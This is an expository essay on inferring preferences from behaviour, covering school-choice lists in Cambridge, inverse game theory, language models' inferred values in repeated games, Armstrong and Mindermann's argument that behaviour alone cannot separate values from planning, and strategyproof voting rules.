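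The next step was to find the utilities. Write L(j) for the chance that the submitted list gives at school j, L′(j) for the chance under some other list, and v(j) for what the school is worth to the family. The submitted list is the best one only if

Σ L(j) · v(j) ≥ Σ L′(j) · v(j) for every other list.

Each family's list thus limits its utilities to a region, as the list in the example limited u(b) to at least 0.29 of u(a). The researchers assumed that a school's value depends on its appeal to different groups of families, on distance, and on a personal taste that follows a bell curve across families. A computer then alternated between drawing each family's utilities from its region and updating the estimated spread of tastes, until the two were consistent. They measured utility in miles, so a family would travel one extra mile for a school whose utility is 1 higher.

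This yields the distribution of preferences in the city, which is enough for a district planning where to add seats. A system meant to serve one particular family can only narrow that family's preferences to a region of possibilities, then use the rest of the population to estimate which preferences within that region are likely.

### What the Cambridge lists had hidden

The model implies that 83 per cent of children got the school at the top of their list, but only 72 per cent got their true first choice. Among paid-lunch children the figures were 79 and 65 per cent. Graham & Parks was the favourite of about 25 per cent of all children, though only 14 per cent listed it first. Education researchers had earlier thought that when a high share of children in Boston and Minneapolis got their stated first choice, it showed that families were satisfied or had varied tastes. It could equally mean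 that families had given up on getting the schools they wanted.

Recovering preferences also lets researchers predict what people would do under rules nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of this kind in Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The researchers used behaviour under the existing tax to estimate what Danes want from their cars, then simulated alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off.

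Agarwal and Somaini did the same for a switch to deferred acceptance, a procedure that makes it safe to list schools in one's true order. The switch would help the average child by an amount worth 0.065 miles if the Cambridge lists were sincere, but hurt the average child by 0.078 miles (about 400 feet) if they were strategic. The harm arises because families with a strong wish for one school could no longer improve their chances by gambling on it.

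One result looks less convincing. About half of children had at most two schools that their families preferred to going without a place in the main round if the lists are read as strategic, but five or more if they are read as sincere. The difference comes from families whose second and third choices were schools their children had little chance of getting into. Read strategically, these lists imply that the families disliked the safer schools they could have listed instead. That is plausible, since the district later placed 92 per cent of the children left without a place in one of its schools. But a family that simply listed its three favourites would have submitted the same list.

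### What the families believed

All of this depends on what families thought their chances were. Suppose the true chance at school a is 0.8, but the family has heard that it is 0.2 and lists school b first, where its chance is 0.7. A learner that knows the rules and uses the true figure concludes that u(b) is at least 1.14 times u(a), and so that the family prefers b, even though the family may like a twice as much.

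Agarwal and Somaini tried three assumptions about families' beliefs. With rational expectations, families know the true chances of admission for a child with their priorities. With adaptive expectations, they rely on the previous year's chances. With coarse expectations, they know how competitive each school is overall but not how the odds differ for children with priority or subsidised meals. A fourth model mixes families who know the true chances with naive families who list schools in their true order of preference, whatever their chances. Under this model, about a third of families are naive.

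The table gives the estimated value of Graham & Parks under each assumption, in miles above the average Cambridge school.

| Assumption about the lists | Paid-lunch families | Free-lunch families |
|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 1.29 | 0.40 |
| Strategic, rational expectations | 1.93 | −0.20 |
| Strategic, adaptive expectations | 1.89 | −0.19 |
| Strategic, coarse expectations | 1.85 | 0.47 |
| Mixture with naive families | 1.53 | 0.52 |

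The three strategic models nearly agree for paid-lunch families, but not for families eligible for free or cheaper meals. Graham & Parks rarely turned these families' children away, yet few applied. If the parents knew how good the odds were, they must not have cared for the school. If they had heard only that it was hard to get into, they may have liked it but not applied. The estimates for this group are imprecise, and the lists alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

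The share of children who got their true first choice varies less. It is between 72 and 74 per cent under all three kinds of belief and about 77 per cent in the mixture, so it depends more on how many families were strategic than on what those families believed.

A good fit does not help much in choosing among these models. If families have rational expectations, 97 per cent of the submitted lists were best for some set of utilities. This is weak support, because almost any list is best for some family unless it includes a school with no chance of admission. For the same reason, we can't tell naive families from strategic ones with different tastes from the lists alone. The mixture model separates them only by assuming that both groups have the same spread of preferences. A similar study in Barcelona estimated that more than 94 per cent of families were strategic.

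One solution is to ask people what they believe. Adam Kapor, Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman surveyed students in New Haven, Connecticut, and used the answers to estimate the students' beliefs about admission cut-offs. According to Agarwal and Somaini, the three researchers then extended the Cambridge method to infer preferences using those beliefs instead of assumed ones. This is probably the most natural fix, but it no longer learns from behaviour alone, and it can go wrong if people report their beliefs inaccurately.

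### When there are only two players

A family in Cambridge can take its odds as given because no single applicant changes them. But in a game between two people, each player's odds depend on what the other does. Inverse game theory is the study of which payoffs would explain all the players' behaviour at once. When the game has many steps and each move changes the situation, the problem is called multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

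The usual assumption is that the players are in equilibrium. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, define an inverse Nash equilibrium as a set of payoffs for which the observed strategies are an equilibrium. For each player and each alternative strategy, this gives an inequality like the ones for school lists:

payoff from what the player did ≥ payoff from the alternative, with everyone else's strategies unchanged.

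Many payoffs satisfy these inequalities. If every outcome is worth the same to everyone, nobody can gain by changing strategy, so constant payoffs fit any behaviour. When Adam and Eve both play Hawk, all we learn about Adam is that he likes mutual Hawk at least as much as playing Dove against her Hawk. This is true of all three Adams from the last section.

Varying the odds worked for the schools, but it doesn't always work here. The original and the quarrelsome Adam both play Hawk whatever they believe about Eve, so only a change in the rules, such as letting her copy Adam's move, can distinguish them. Knowing the game is therefore not enough to recover the preferences, because in some games, players with different preferences make the same choice whatever they believe.

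Researchers respond by restricting the payoffs, for instance by assuming that a firm's payoff is its revenue minus an unknown cost per unit, so that only the cost has to be found. Goktas and colleagues use two competing procedures, one that picks values for the unknowns to leave the players as little as possible to gain by deviating, and another that looks for the deviations that gain the most. They prove that, for a large class of games, this method reaches a solution in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. None of the five earlier methods they list for games with many steps had that guarantee. In a test on Spanish electricity markets, their method predicted prices better than a standard statistical forecast.

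That is good evidence that the method can find payoffs that fit and predict the players' choices, but it is no evidence that those payoffs are the players' own. The search stops at one set of values that explains the data, and there may be others.

### What mistakes reveal

Perfect players make the observer's job harder. If someone always takes the better action, we learn that it is better but not by how much. Players who sometimes slip give away more, provided they slip less often when more is at stake. A quantal response equilibrium builds this in. Each player follows the noisily rational model and takes the other's noise into account. Writing μ(a) for how often a player takes action a, we get an equation where we previously had an inequality:

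expected payoff of a − expected payoff of a′ = ln(μ(a) ÷ μ(a′)) ÷ β.

Penalty kicks in football make a simple example. Suppose a shot to the left is worth L to the kicker if the goalkeeper dives the other way, a shot to the right is worth R on the same terms, and a shot is worth nothing if the keeper guesses correctly. Whatever the kicker gains, the keeper loses. We observe that the kicker shoots left half the time, and that the keeper dives to that side 60 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the two players' behaviour gives

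0.4L − 0.6R = ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0, from the kicker, and

0.5L − 0.5R = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41, from the keeper.

The solution is L ≈ 2.4 and R ≈ 1.6, so an unguarded shot to the left is worth about 1.5 times as much as one to the right. The keeper guards the left, so the kicker doesn't favour it. An observer who looked only at where the kicker shoots would therefore think the two sides equally attractive.

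Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, work out when payoffs can be recovered from behaviour in general. If one player has m actions and the other n, their behaviour supplies m + n − 2 equations, while the table of payoffs has m × n entries. With ten actions each, that is 18 equations for 100 unknowns. They therefore assume that every payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, so only the weights are unknown. They prove that the weights are unique exactly when there are as many independent equations as weights. When there are fewer, their method returns all the weights that fit the equations. For games with many steps, the learner must also estimate how each action changes the situation, to separate the action's immediate reward from the value of the situation it leads to.

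The result covers only zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. That assumption is why the keeper's dives could count as evidence about what the kicker wants. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Eve's behaviour is no evidence about Adam's payoffs. Adam's own slips would not help either, because Hawk is worth 1 more than Dove to both the original and the quarrelsome Adam, so they would slip equally often.

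The method also assumes that β is known, but in practice it rarely is. *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, by Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), shows the problem this causes. If we double β and halve every payoff, the predicted behaviour stays the same, so we can't tell careful players with little at stake from careless players with a lot at stake. In the penalty example, β = 2 would give L ≈ 1.2 and R ≈ 0.8. The paper gets round this by fixing the overall size of the payoff weights in advance. If the chosen size is wrong, the estimates of β and of the stakes are wrong too, but the proportions between the weights are still correct.

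This loss is limited, because multiplying all of someone's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change how they rank outcomes or gambles. For example, the kicker's left side is worth one and a half times the right whatever β is. But we can't measure how much the game matters to one person compared with another.

More seriously, people's mistakes may not follow the formula. A kicker who shoots right out of habit will look like one who values that side more. Both papers test their methods mainly on data generated by the kind of noisy equilibrium they assume. These tests confirm the mathematics but can't show how far real players depart from that equilibrium.

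### People who are still learning to play

Equilibrium is a strong assumption to make about people who are new to a game. A weaker one is that they get better with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), considers an observer who watches someone learn by trial and error. The observer sees the person's actions but not their rewards.

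In one version the person is a no-regret learner. Their regret after T rounds is what they would have earned by taking the best action every time, minus what they did earn:

regret = T · R(best action) − Σ R(action taken in each round).

A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The learner may explore at first and use any method, as long as they eventually do about as well as the best fixed action.

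An observer can learn which action is best from such a person by always guessing that it is the one they took last. In total, these guesses lose barely more than the person's own early mistakes did. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no procedure can be sure of recovering the rewards of the other actions. Suppose a viewer tries two comedies and then watches only thrillers. They might like comedies almost as much as thrillers, or they might hate them, and an observer couldn't tell which even after years of seeing them choose thrillers.

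An observer can learn more if the person keeps making mistakes. In the paper's other version, the viewer follows the noisily rational model with a fixed β, using reward estimates that become accurate over time. They will still watch an occasional comedy, more often if it is a close second. An observer who knows β can match rewards to the observed frequencies and recover them all, up to a constant added to every reward. This again depends on the viewer making errors and on the assumption that we know what kind of errors they are.

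These results concern one person facing fixed rewards, with no opponents. The negative result still applies to games, because a game against someone who always makes the same move is equivalent to that one-person problem. The positive results may not carry over, because the best action can change from round to round when opponents are also learning. Even a correct guess about the best action doesn't by itself identify the outcome the person hopes for.

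### Separating values from planning in language models

With language models, researchers can, to a degree, control what players believe and check estimated preferences against known ones, neither of which they can do with people. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three models play games of up to five rounds against a scripted partner. In one game, players contribute to a common fund; in another, they pay to avoid a shared loss; and in the third, they draw on a resource that can run out. The prompt stated the partner's rule, such as taking the same action every time or copying the model's last move, so the researchers didn't have to guess which beliefs to assume.

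A small contribution could mean that a model puts little weight on its partner's payoff, or that it fails to look ahead to the partner's response. The researchers therefore estimated the model's preferences and its planning together. Their utility function has weights for the model's own money, the partner's money, the gap between the two and an environmental result. Separate parameters describe how the model chooses its moves given those weights: how far it plans ahead, how much it discounts later rounds, how reliably it picks the better action, whether it tends to repeat itself and how often it chooses at random. The researchers predicted unseen choices better when they allowed for these imperfections than when they assumed perfect planning, and estimates from one game kept some predictive value in the others.

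The same models completed 15 sets of simpler tasks, such as dividing money, with no partner who could respond. Their answers implied that they weighted the other party's payoff about as much as their own. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. This gap appeared even in final rounds, where there was nothing left to plan, so poor planning can't explain it. Preferences fitted to the simple tasks would have predicted more generous play than occurred, most clearly in the common-fund game.

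The researchers then told the models what to value, so they could compare the estimates with a known target. The estimates recovered the broad priorities well, with correlations between intended and estimated weights of 0.87 to 0.92 across the three games, but they did not recover finer differences well. Instructions to put a third or a half of the weight on money produced nearly the same estimates, 0.47 and 0.48.

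Models told to care only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1. The estimate was 0.99 in the game about avoiding a shared loss and 0.42 in the one about the shared resource. The models may have followed the instruction less faithfully in the second game, but the game's structure may also explain the lower estimate. Drawing less from the resource protects it and can also raise a player's own earnings by reducing crowding. When it does both, the choice to draw less is poor evidence of whether the player cares about the environment or about earnings.

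## The view that behaviour alone cannot settle what people prefer

The methods in the last section all started from something the observer already knew, such as the admission rules in Cambridge or the formula linking a player's payoffs to their mistakes in penalty kicks. Some economists and AI researchers have asked what can be learned without that knowledge, and two theorems suggest that choices then reveal very little. One shows that an observer who doesn't know what game people are playing can explain any choices as the result of some game. The other shows that an observer who knows the situation perfectly, but not how people turn their wants into actions, can attribute any wants to them.

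### A game for every pattern of choices

In *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, Bossert and Sprumont (2013) imagine an observer who sees which option is chosen from every possible menu. This complete record is called a choice function. Suppose the options are 1, 2 and 3, and that 1 is chosen from {1, 2} and {1, 3}, 2 from {2, 3}, and 3 from {1, 2, 3}.

No ranking produces these choices, because option 3 loses to each of the others in a choice between two but wins when all three are available. A learner that assumes a single sincere chooser would have to treat at least one of the choices as a mistake.

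A game can produce them even when no player makes a mistake. The theorem concerns finite games of perfect information, in which players move one at a time, know all the earlier moves, and finish after a limited number of turns. We can draw such a game as a tree, with a player at each fork and an option at the end of each branch. We solve the tree by backward induction, working out what the last players would pick, then what the players before them would pick given that, and so on back to the start. When an option is unavailable, we cut the branches that lead to it and solve what is left.

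Bossert and Sprumont's game for this case has five players, whom we can call Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Fay.

- Ann moves first and hands the decision to Ben or Cal. She likes 1 best, then 3, then 2.
- Ben picks 1 or 2, and prefers 2.
- Cal hands the decision to Dee or Fay. He likes 2 best, then 3, then 1.
- Dee picks 1 or 3, and prefers 3.
- Fay picks 1 or 2, and prefers 1.

With all three options available, Dee would pick 3 and Fay would pick 1, so Cal would go to Dee. Ben would pick 2. Ann can therefore get 2 through Ben or 3 through Cal, and she goes to Cal. The other menus work the same way.

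| Menu | Result if Ann goes to Ben | Result if Ann goes to Cal | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Ann always likes option 1 best. When the menu is 1 and 3, she can get 1 because Ben has nothing else to pick. When option 2 is also available, Ben takes that instead, and Ann settles for 3. An observer who saw only the second result and thought Ann had simply chosen it would conclude that 3 was her favourite.

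Bossert and Sprumont prove that a game like this exists for every choice function on any finite set of options. Binmore had conceded that an analyst who fills in the payoffs afterwards can make any play of a sequential game fit backward induction. Bossert and Sprumont also let the analyst invent the players and the game tree, so the analyst can explain the choices from every menu at once rather than a single play.

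### How the proof works

The proof builds complicated games out of simpler ones. If the choices fit a ranking, a game with one player can produce them. Otherwise we find the ranking that fits best and count the exceptions, which are the menus where it fails. In the example, the ranking 1, 2, 3 fits every choice except the one from the full menu, so there is one exception. Bossert and Sprumont first construct a game for any choice function with a single exception.

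Now suppose there are several exceptions, two of them at menus M and N. Let G be a game that produces the original choices, except that the choice at M is the one the ranking recommends. Let H be a game that does the same for N instead of M. Each game's choices have fewer exceptions than the original, so we can assume that we already know how to build G and H.

Next, add a new player at the start who decides whether to play G or H. At most menus both games lead to the original choice, so it doesn't matter which they pick. At M only H leads to the original choice, and at N only G does, so at both menus the new player must prefer the original choice to the altered one.

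A single ranking can always meet both requirements. They would conflict only if the original choice at M were the altered choice at N, and the original choice at N were the altered choice at M. That is impossible, because an altered choice always ranks higher in the best-fitting ranking than the original it replaces, so each option would have to rank above the other. Repeating this step covers any number of exceptions.

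### What changes when the observer knows the players

The theorem relies on the observer seeing only which option results, not how many players there are or who moves when. The same option may also appear at the end of several branches, as option 1 does three times in Ann's game. Bossert and Sprumont report earlier work by Yongsheng Xu and Lin Zhou showing that some choice functions become impossible if each option may appear only once.

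Fixing the tree and the players makes choices testable. Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, suppose that the observer knows both and sees the result every time someone cuts some of the branches. Their simplest tree could describe a loan. A lender refuses or lends, and a borrower who gets the money repays or defaults. Suppose we observe the following:

- When every move is possible, the lender refuses.
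- When default is impossible, the lender lends and the borrower repays.
- When repayment is impossible, the lender refuses.
- When the lender has to lend, the borrower defaults.

This makes sense if the lender likes repayment best, then no loan, then default, and the borrower would rather default than repay. If one person had made both moves, the same observations would be contradictory, because that person would prefer repayment to no loan, no loan to default, and default to repayment.

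Ray and Zhou prove that some set of preferences, combined with backward induction, explains the results exactly when three conditions hold. First, each player's choices between pairs of endings must not form a cycle, which is the condition the single person would break. Second, the result of a game must also be the result of any later part of it that play passes through. If a loan ends in repayment when everyone is free to choose, the borrower must also repay when the lender has no choice but to lend. Third, no player may pass up a move that leads to an ending they have shown they prefer. For example, a lender who lends when repayment is certain can't refuse a borrower who would freely repay.

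Even a full set of results that passes this test leaves some preferences unknown. The borrower never chooses between getting no loan and anything else, so we can't tell whether one who defaults was glad to get the money or would rather have been turned down. Ray and Zhou note that we can't infer a player's preference between two outcomes from their actions if the player can't switch from one outcome to the other by changing only their own action. Darcy is in this position because he cannot choose whether Elizabeth accepts him.

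If the results fail the test, the players do not reason as backward induction requires. The observer then needs another account of how they reason before inferring anything about what they want.

### Separating what people want from how they plan

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask where that account could come from. They give the observer everything else. The observer understands the environment and knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, including ones that never arise. The unknowns are the person's reward function and their planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward function R explain a policy π if

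p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, because we can pick a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

The strategic voter backs B if the other votes leave B and C tied, and backs A if they leave A tied with B or C. At least five explanations fit this behaviour.

| Explanation | What the voter wants | How the voter plans |
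|---|---|---|
| Sensible | A wins: 2; B wins: 1; C wins: 0 | Casts the ballot with the best result |
| Fixed | Every result is worth 0 | Follows a rule: B if B and C are tied, otherwise A |
| Greedy | 1 for casting the ballot this voter does cast, 0 for any other | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Reversed greedy | −1 for casting that ballot, 0 for any other | Takes the lowest immediate reward |
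| Reversed sensible | A wins: −2; B wins: −1; C wins: 0 | Casts the ballot with the worst result |

In the reversed greedy explanation, the voter wants C to win but always does whatever most hurts C's chances. Armstrong and Mindermann call the fixed, greedy and reversed greedy explanations degenerate because they fit the behaviour by copying the policy into the planner or the reward function.

A system that tried to help this voter would need to know which explanation was right, because electing A is the best result under the sensible explanation and the worst under its reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its shortfall at least half the largest possible shortfall.

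### Why simplicity does not help

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out voters like the last one, even if they seem absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure equal to the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out. A program that contains a planner and a reward function needs only a short extra instruction to work out the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself.

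We can also build explanations from the policy. The fixed explanation adds an instruction to ignore rewards. The greedy one adds a reward of 1 for each action that matches the policy and an instruction to take the action with the highest reward. Each addition is a few lines long, so these explanations are about as short as any can be. Reversing an explanation takes only two more minus signs.

For a voter as rational as ours, the sensible explanation is about as short as the others. Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that for real people it would be longer, because it would have to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of someone's purchases would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. People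 also disagree about what is irrational, and change their own minds about it, so the policy alone doesn't determine what counts as irrational.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last part as a conjecture, and it's the least secure step in their argument. Even without it, the tie means that favouring simpler explanations can't distinguish a want from its opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, and in a specially designed language the sensible explanation could be a single symbol. The result therefore applies only to languages that can express operations such as "reverse the sign" briefly. But designing a language to favour sensible explanations means deciding in advance which explanations are sensible. Counting running time as well as length doesn't single them out either, since the fixed planner runs about as fast as the policy it copies.

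### Why changing the situation helped before

All this seems to conflict with the last section, where changes in the odds of admission revealed more about families' preferences. Rawat and Rust cite an even stronger result, by Haoyang Cao and colleagues, for agents whose actions affect what happens next. If we observe such an agent in two environments that respond differently enough to its actions, we can identify its rewards up to a constant.

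These results assume a planner, so they don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. They assume that the agent maximises expected reward, apart from noise of a known kind, and that the observer knows what the agent believes about its environment. Under these assumptions, observing the agent in a second environment can expose a false reward function. Rawat and Rust give the example of a reward function that sets each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This function fits any behaviour perfectly, much as the greedy explanation does. But people often take an action for its later consequences, which this function counts as part of the action's immediate reward. When those consequences change, it can predict the wrong behaviour.

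If the planner is unknown, observing choices in a new situation may not reveal what someone prefers. The family listed school b first when its chance at school a was 0.2, and a first when that chance rose to 0.6. It might dread both schools, value a at −1 and b at −0.5, and always submit the worst list it can. In the first year, listing b is worth 0.7 × −0.5 = −0.35 and listing a is worth −0.2, so it lists b. In the second year, listing a is worth −0.6, so it lists a. At any odds, this reversed explanation predicts the same choices as the sensible one, in which the family likes both schools and submits the best list it can.

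*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a general version of the problem, in which two hypotheses about a person assign the same probability to everything an observer could record but call for different actions on the person's behalf. Any method that relies on the records alone must be wrong at least half the time under one of the hypotheses. Its chance of taking a given action is the same under both, and the chances of taking two different actions can't add up to more than 1. A longer record doesn't change this. An intervention that makes the hypotheses predict different things would help, as would a reliable statement from the person or a good reason to rule one hypothesis out.

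Recent estimation methods still need an assumption about how people plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a simple way to compute rewards, but it assumes the usual noisily rational model and notes that the computed rewards may not be the person's own if the person decides in some other way. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about inferring how an agent pictures the world, rather than what it wants, by changing one feature of its environment at a time. The theorem also holds only for a certain class of agents.

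If we assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the implausible idea that a family schemes to get the school it hates most. But we can't use that assumption to distinguish a strategic family from a naive one, since both are trying to get a good school. Strategic behaviour matters here because it leaves the observer with several plausible accounts of how families choose. In Cambridge, the estimated appeal of Graham & Parks depended on whether the researchers assumed families were strategic or naive.

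Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show that the same choice can plausibly come from opposite preferences. Alice must call or fold against Bob. Her cards beat anything he could hold except a pair of tens, which is unlikely, but he is betting as if he had them. She calls. She may want his money and think, given the odds, that he does not have the tens. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win a big pot, and think from his confidence that he does. Either way, she is acting rationally on her beliefs. We could tell which she wants by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this would already rely on many assumptions about how people act on what they want.

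### Making the assumptions explicit

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude from this that preferences are unknowable. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. The same theorem applies to them, so they must share assumptions, not drawn from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that a system that learns preferences will need some built in.

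*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes one candidate assumption, resource rationality, which treats people's mistakes as the result of making good use of limited time, memory and attention. For instance, someone might act from habit because planning each action afresh would take too much effort. Reversed planners are implausible under this assumption, because finding the worst option takes as much effort as finding the best, so always picking it would save nothing. The paper says only that the assumption "may" avoid the problem.

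Armstrong and Mindermann had already objected that this kind of solution would be extremely hard to carry out, and that explaining biases as good ways of solving our ancestors' problems would confuse human goals with what evolution selected for. The second objection has less force if the biases are explained by the limits of people today. Still, assuming resource rationality doesn't settle every case. A given ballot could be a sincere vote that saves the trouble of studying polls or a strategic vote that may be worth that trouble, and either can be a sensible use of effort.

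Another option is to learn the planner from cases where the rewards are known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests. If we tell someone to win a chess game and watch them play, a reversed planner predicts that they will try to lose, and we can discard it. We then use the learned planner to infer the aims of people whose aims are unknown. This assumes that people adopt the aims we give them, and that they plan in much the same way when pursuing their own. The second assumption may not hold for strategic choices, because a volunteer in an experiment has less reason than a parent applying to schools to find out what everyone else is doing.

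### Testing claims about what people want

A claim about someone's preferences also predicts what they would do in a different situation. If the voter likes A best, they should switch to A once polls show A level with B. If they like B best, they should still vote for B.

These tests are especially useful when everyone is stuck with a result that nobody chose. If Adam and Eve play Hawk because neither can rely on the other, they should sign a binding agreement to play Dove, whereas they should turn it down if they play Hawk because they enjoy conflict. The tests can't detect a reversed planner, though, because it predicts the same reactions. Once we assume that people plan sensibly, the tests help reveal what they believe and which outcome they are aiming for.

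Tests that change the situation also assume that the preference stays the same. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who wants an orange only because they have eaten apples all week. Similarly, a voter who moves to A after a good poll may have liked A all along, or may have come to like A because A is doing well. Observers often can't arrange such a test anyway. Asking people what they would do if the polls changed is much easier, but then the evidence is what they say rather than what they do.

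### Reasons and values

A stated reason can provide information that a choice leaves out. A voter who says "I voted for B to keep C out" tells us that they prefer B to C and that they considered who could win. Ridout (2023), in *Choosing for the Right Reasons*, gives the example of someone who declines to give to a charity. We think worse of them if they refuse because they are stingy than if they doubt that the charity works, though the act is the same.

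*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that reasons are also closer than preferences to what we want to learn. Before deciding, people judge their options by ideas such as honesty, beauty or health, and weigh those judgements against each other where they can. A learner that knew the judgements could better predict how someone would view an unfamiliar option.

Sometimes people can't weigh their options against each other, for example when choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that researchers collecting data for machine learning often make people choose anyway, and so record preferences those people don't have. People may also still be working out what they value. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value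 Learning*, prove that under broad conditions people benefit from pausing to refine their values before choosing. An interview could then help someone form a preference as well as report it.

In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) outlines an interview that might ask people what they pay attention to when they look for options. In one example, Janet takes a soul-crushing job and says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If that value guided her, she should be able to describe various ways of taking responsibility that she considered. If she looked only for any job that would feed her children, the choice reflects her circumstances more than her values, and Edelman would not count it as evidence of how she wants to live.

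The same questions could help show why the voter chose B. Someone who chose B for B's merits should be able to say what they compared, while someone who chose B to stop C will probably have followed the polls. Edelman doesn't claim that anyone could run such interviews at the scale a recommender system would need. Edelman also accepts that answering takes more self-knowledge than choosing, and that answers are much harder to verify than choices.

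### Relying on norms instead

Another response is to make AI systems depend less on inferred preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a system should follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms. An assistant that helps voters decide how to vote could have a duty to report the polls honestly and leave the decision to them. It would not need to know whether a voter prefers A to B.

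Norms would not remove all need for inference, because an assistant would still have to work out what its user wants from a task. People would also still act strategically when negotiating the rules for a system, since they have reasons to overstate their demands and hide what they would settle for, as a buyer does when haggling over a price.

### Are statements any more reliable than choices?

Economists have often trusted what people choose more than what they say. *Stating the revealed preferences of choice* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a common assumption that choices are the "gold standard" and surveys are a last resort. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* illustrates why with someone who says they love classical music but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. Claiming refined taste takes no effort and may impress people.

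Stated reasons give people further motives to mislead, because the more an observer relies on reasons, the more people gain from having acceptable ones ready. Ridout notes that it is illegal to fire an employee out of personal dislike but legal to fire her for poor work. An employer who dislikes an employee therefore has good reason to complain about her work.

Follow-up questions like Edelman's make lying harder, since people have to invent past examples to support a false value, but they can prepare those too. *Using lying to detect human values* proposes training an AI system to recognise when people lie about facts, then using it on what they say about their values. This rests on a normative assumption of its own, that the signs of lying are the same in both cases. The system would also miss honest mistakes. A reader of the essay replied that most people who claim values they don't live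 by believe what they say and don't notice how they act.

Talking is a kind of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers it too. A perverse enough voter would vote for what they hate and also say the opposite of what they think. Statements are evidence of preferences only if we assume that people usually try to tell the truth. That assumption is reasonable for someone with nothing to gain by lying, and it is very useful because it lets us learn about comparisons that no choice could present. For example, Adam can tell us whether he prefers mutual Dove to mutual Hawk, and the borrower can tell us whether a refusal would have been a relief.

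How honestly and carefully people answer a survey depends on how their answers will be used. If Cambridge had asked families to name their favourite school and used the replies to assign places, the replies would have been as strategic as the lists. An anonymous survey with no effect on admissions removes the reason to lie, but it also gives busy parents less reason to think hard about their answers.

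## The view that the rules should make honest choices pay

Whoever decides how to use people's answers can set rules that reward honesty. This is the aim of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who will respond to them strategically. Its supporters want to remove the reason for strategic choices rather than decode them, so that a learner can take people's reports at face value.

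The rules they look for are strategyproof, meaning that nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever others report. A family facing such a rule doesn't have to guess its chances of admission, so a learner doesn't have to guess what the family believed those chances were. This is a big advantage because uncertainty about beliefs made some of the Cambridge estimates unreliable.

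### Averages and medians

Suppose five raters are deciding how formal a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 20. They want levels 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and each prefers a result closer to their own level. If the developer averages honest reports, the result is 5.4. The rater who wants 10 can report 20 instead, which raises the average to 7.4.

The others can exaggerate too. Suppose the raters who want 2, 4 and 5 all report 0, the one who wants 6 reports 10, and the one who wants 10 reports 20. The average is then 6, which is close to the honest average, and no rater can move it closer to what they want by changing only their own report. But the reports are poor evidence of what anyone wants. A learner that treated them as honest would infer that three of the five raters want no formality at all.

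The median is the middle report in sorted order. It is 5 if everyone is honest, and it stays at 5 if the last rater reports 20. That rater can only lower it, by reporting a level below 5. The raters who want 2 and 4 can only raise it, and the rater who wants 5 already has that result.

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, trace the general result to the economist Hervé Moulin. On a single scale, the median is strategyproof even against groups who coordinate their reports, if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when each person has one best level and likes other levels less the farther they are from it in either direction.

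The median ignores how much each rater cares. It also doesn't force anyone to be honest, because the rater who wants 10 loses nothing by reporting 20. Strategyproofness guarantees that honesty is one of a person's best options, but there may be others, so a learner can't tell from the report whether the person was honest.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) studied rules that choose one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. They proved that if voters may submit any ranking and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, where the winner is always one fixed voter's favourite among the options that can win. No rule like the median is therefore strategyproof in this setting.

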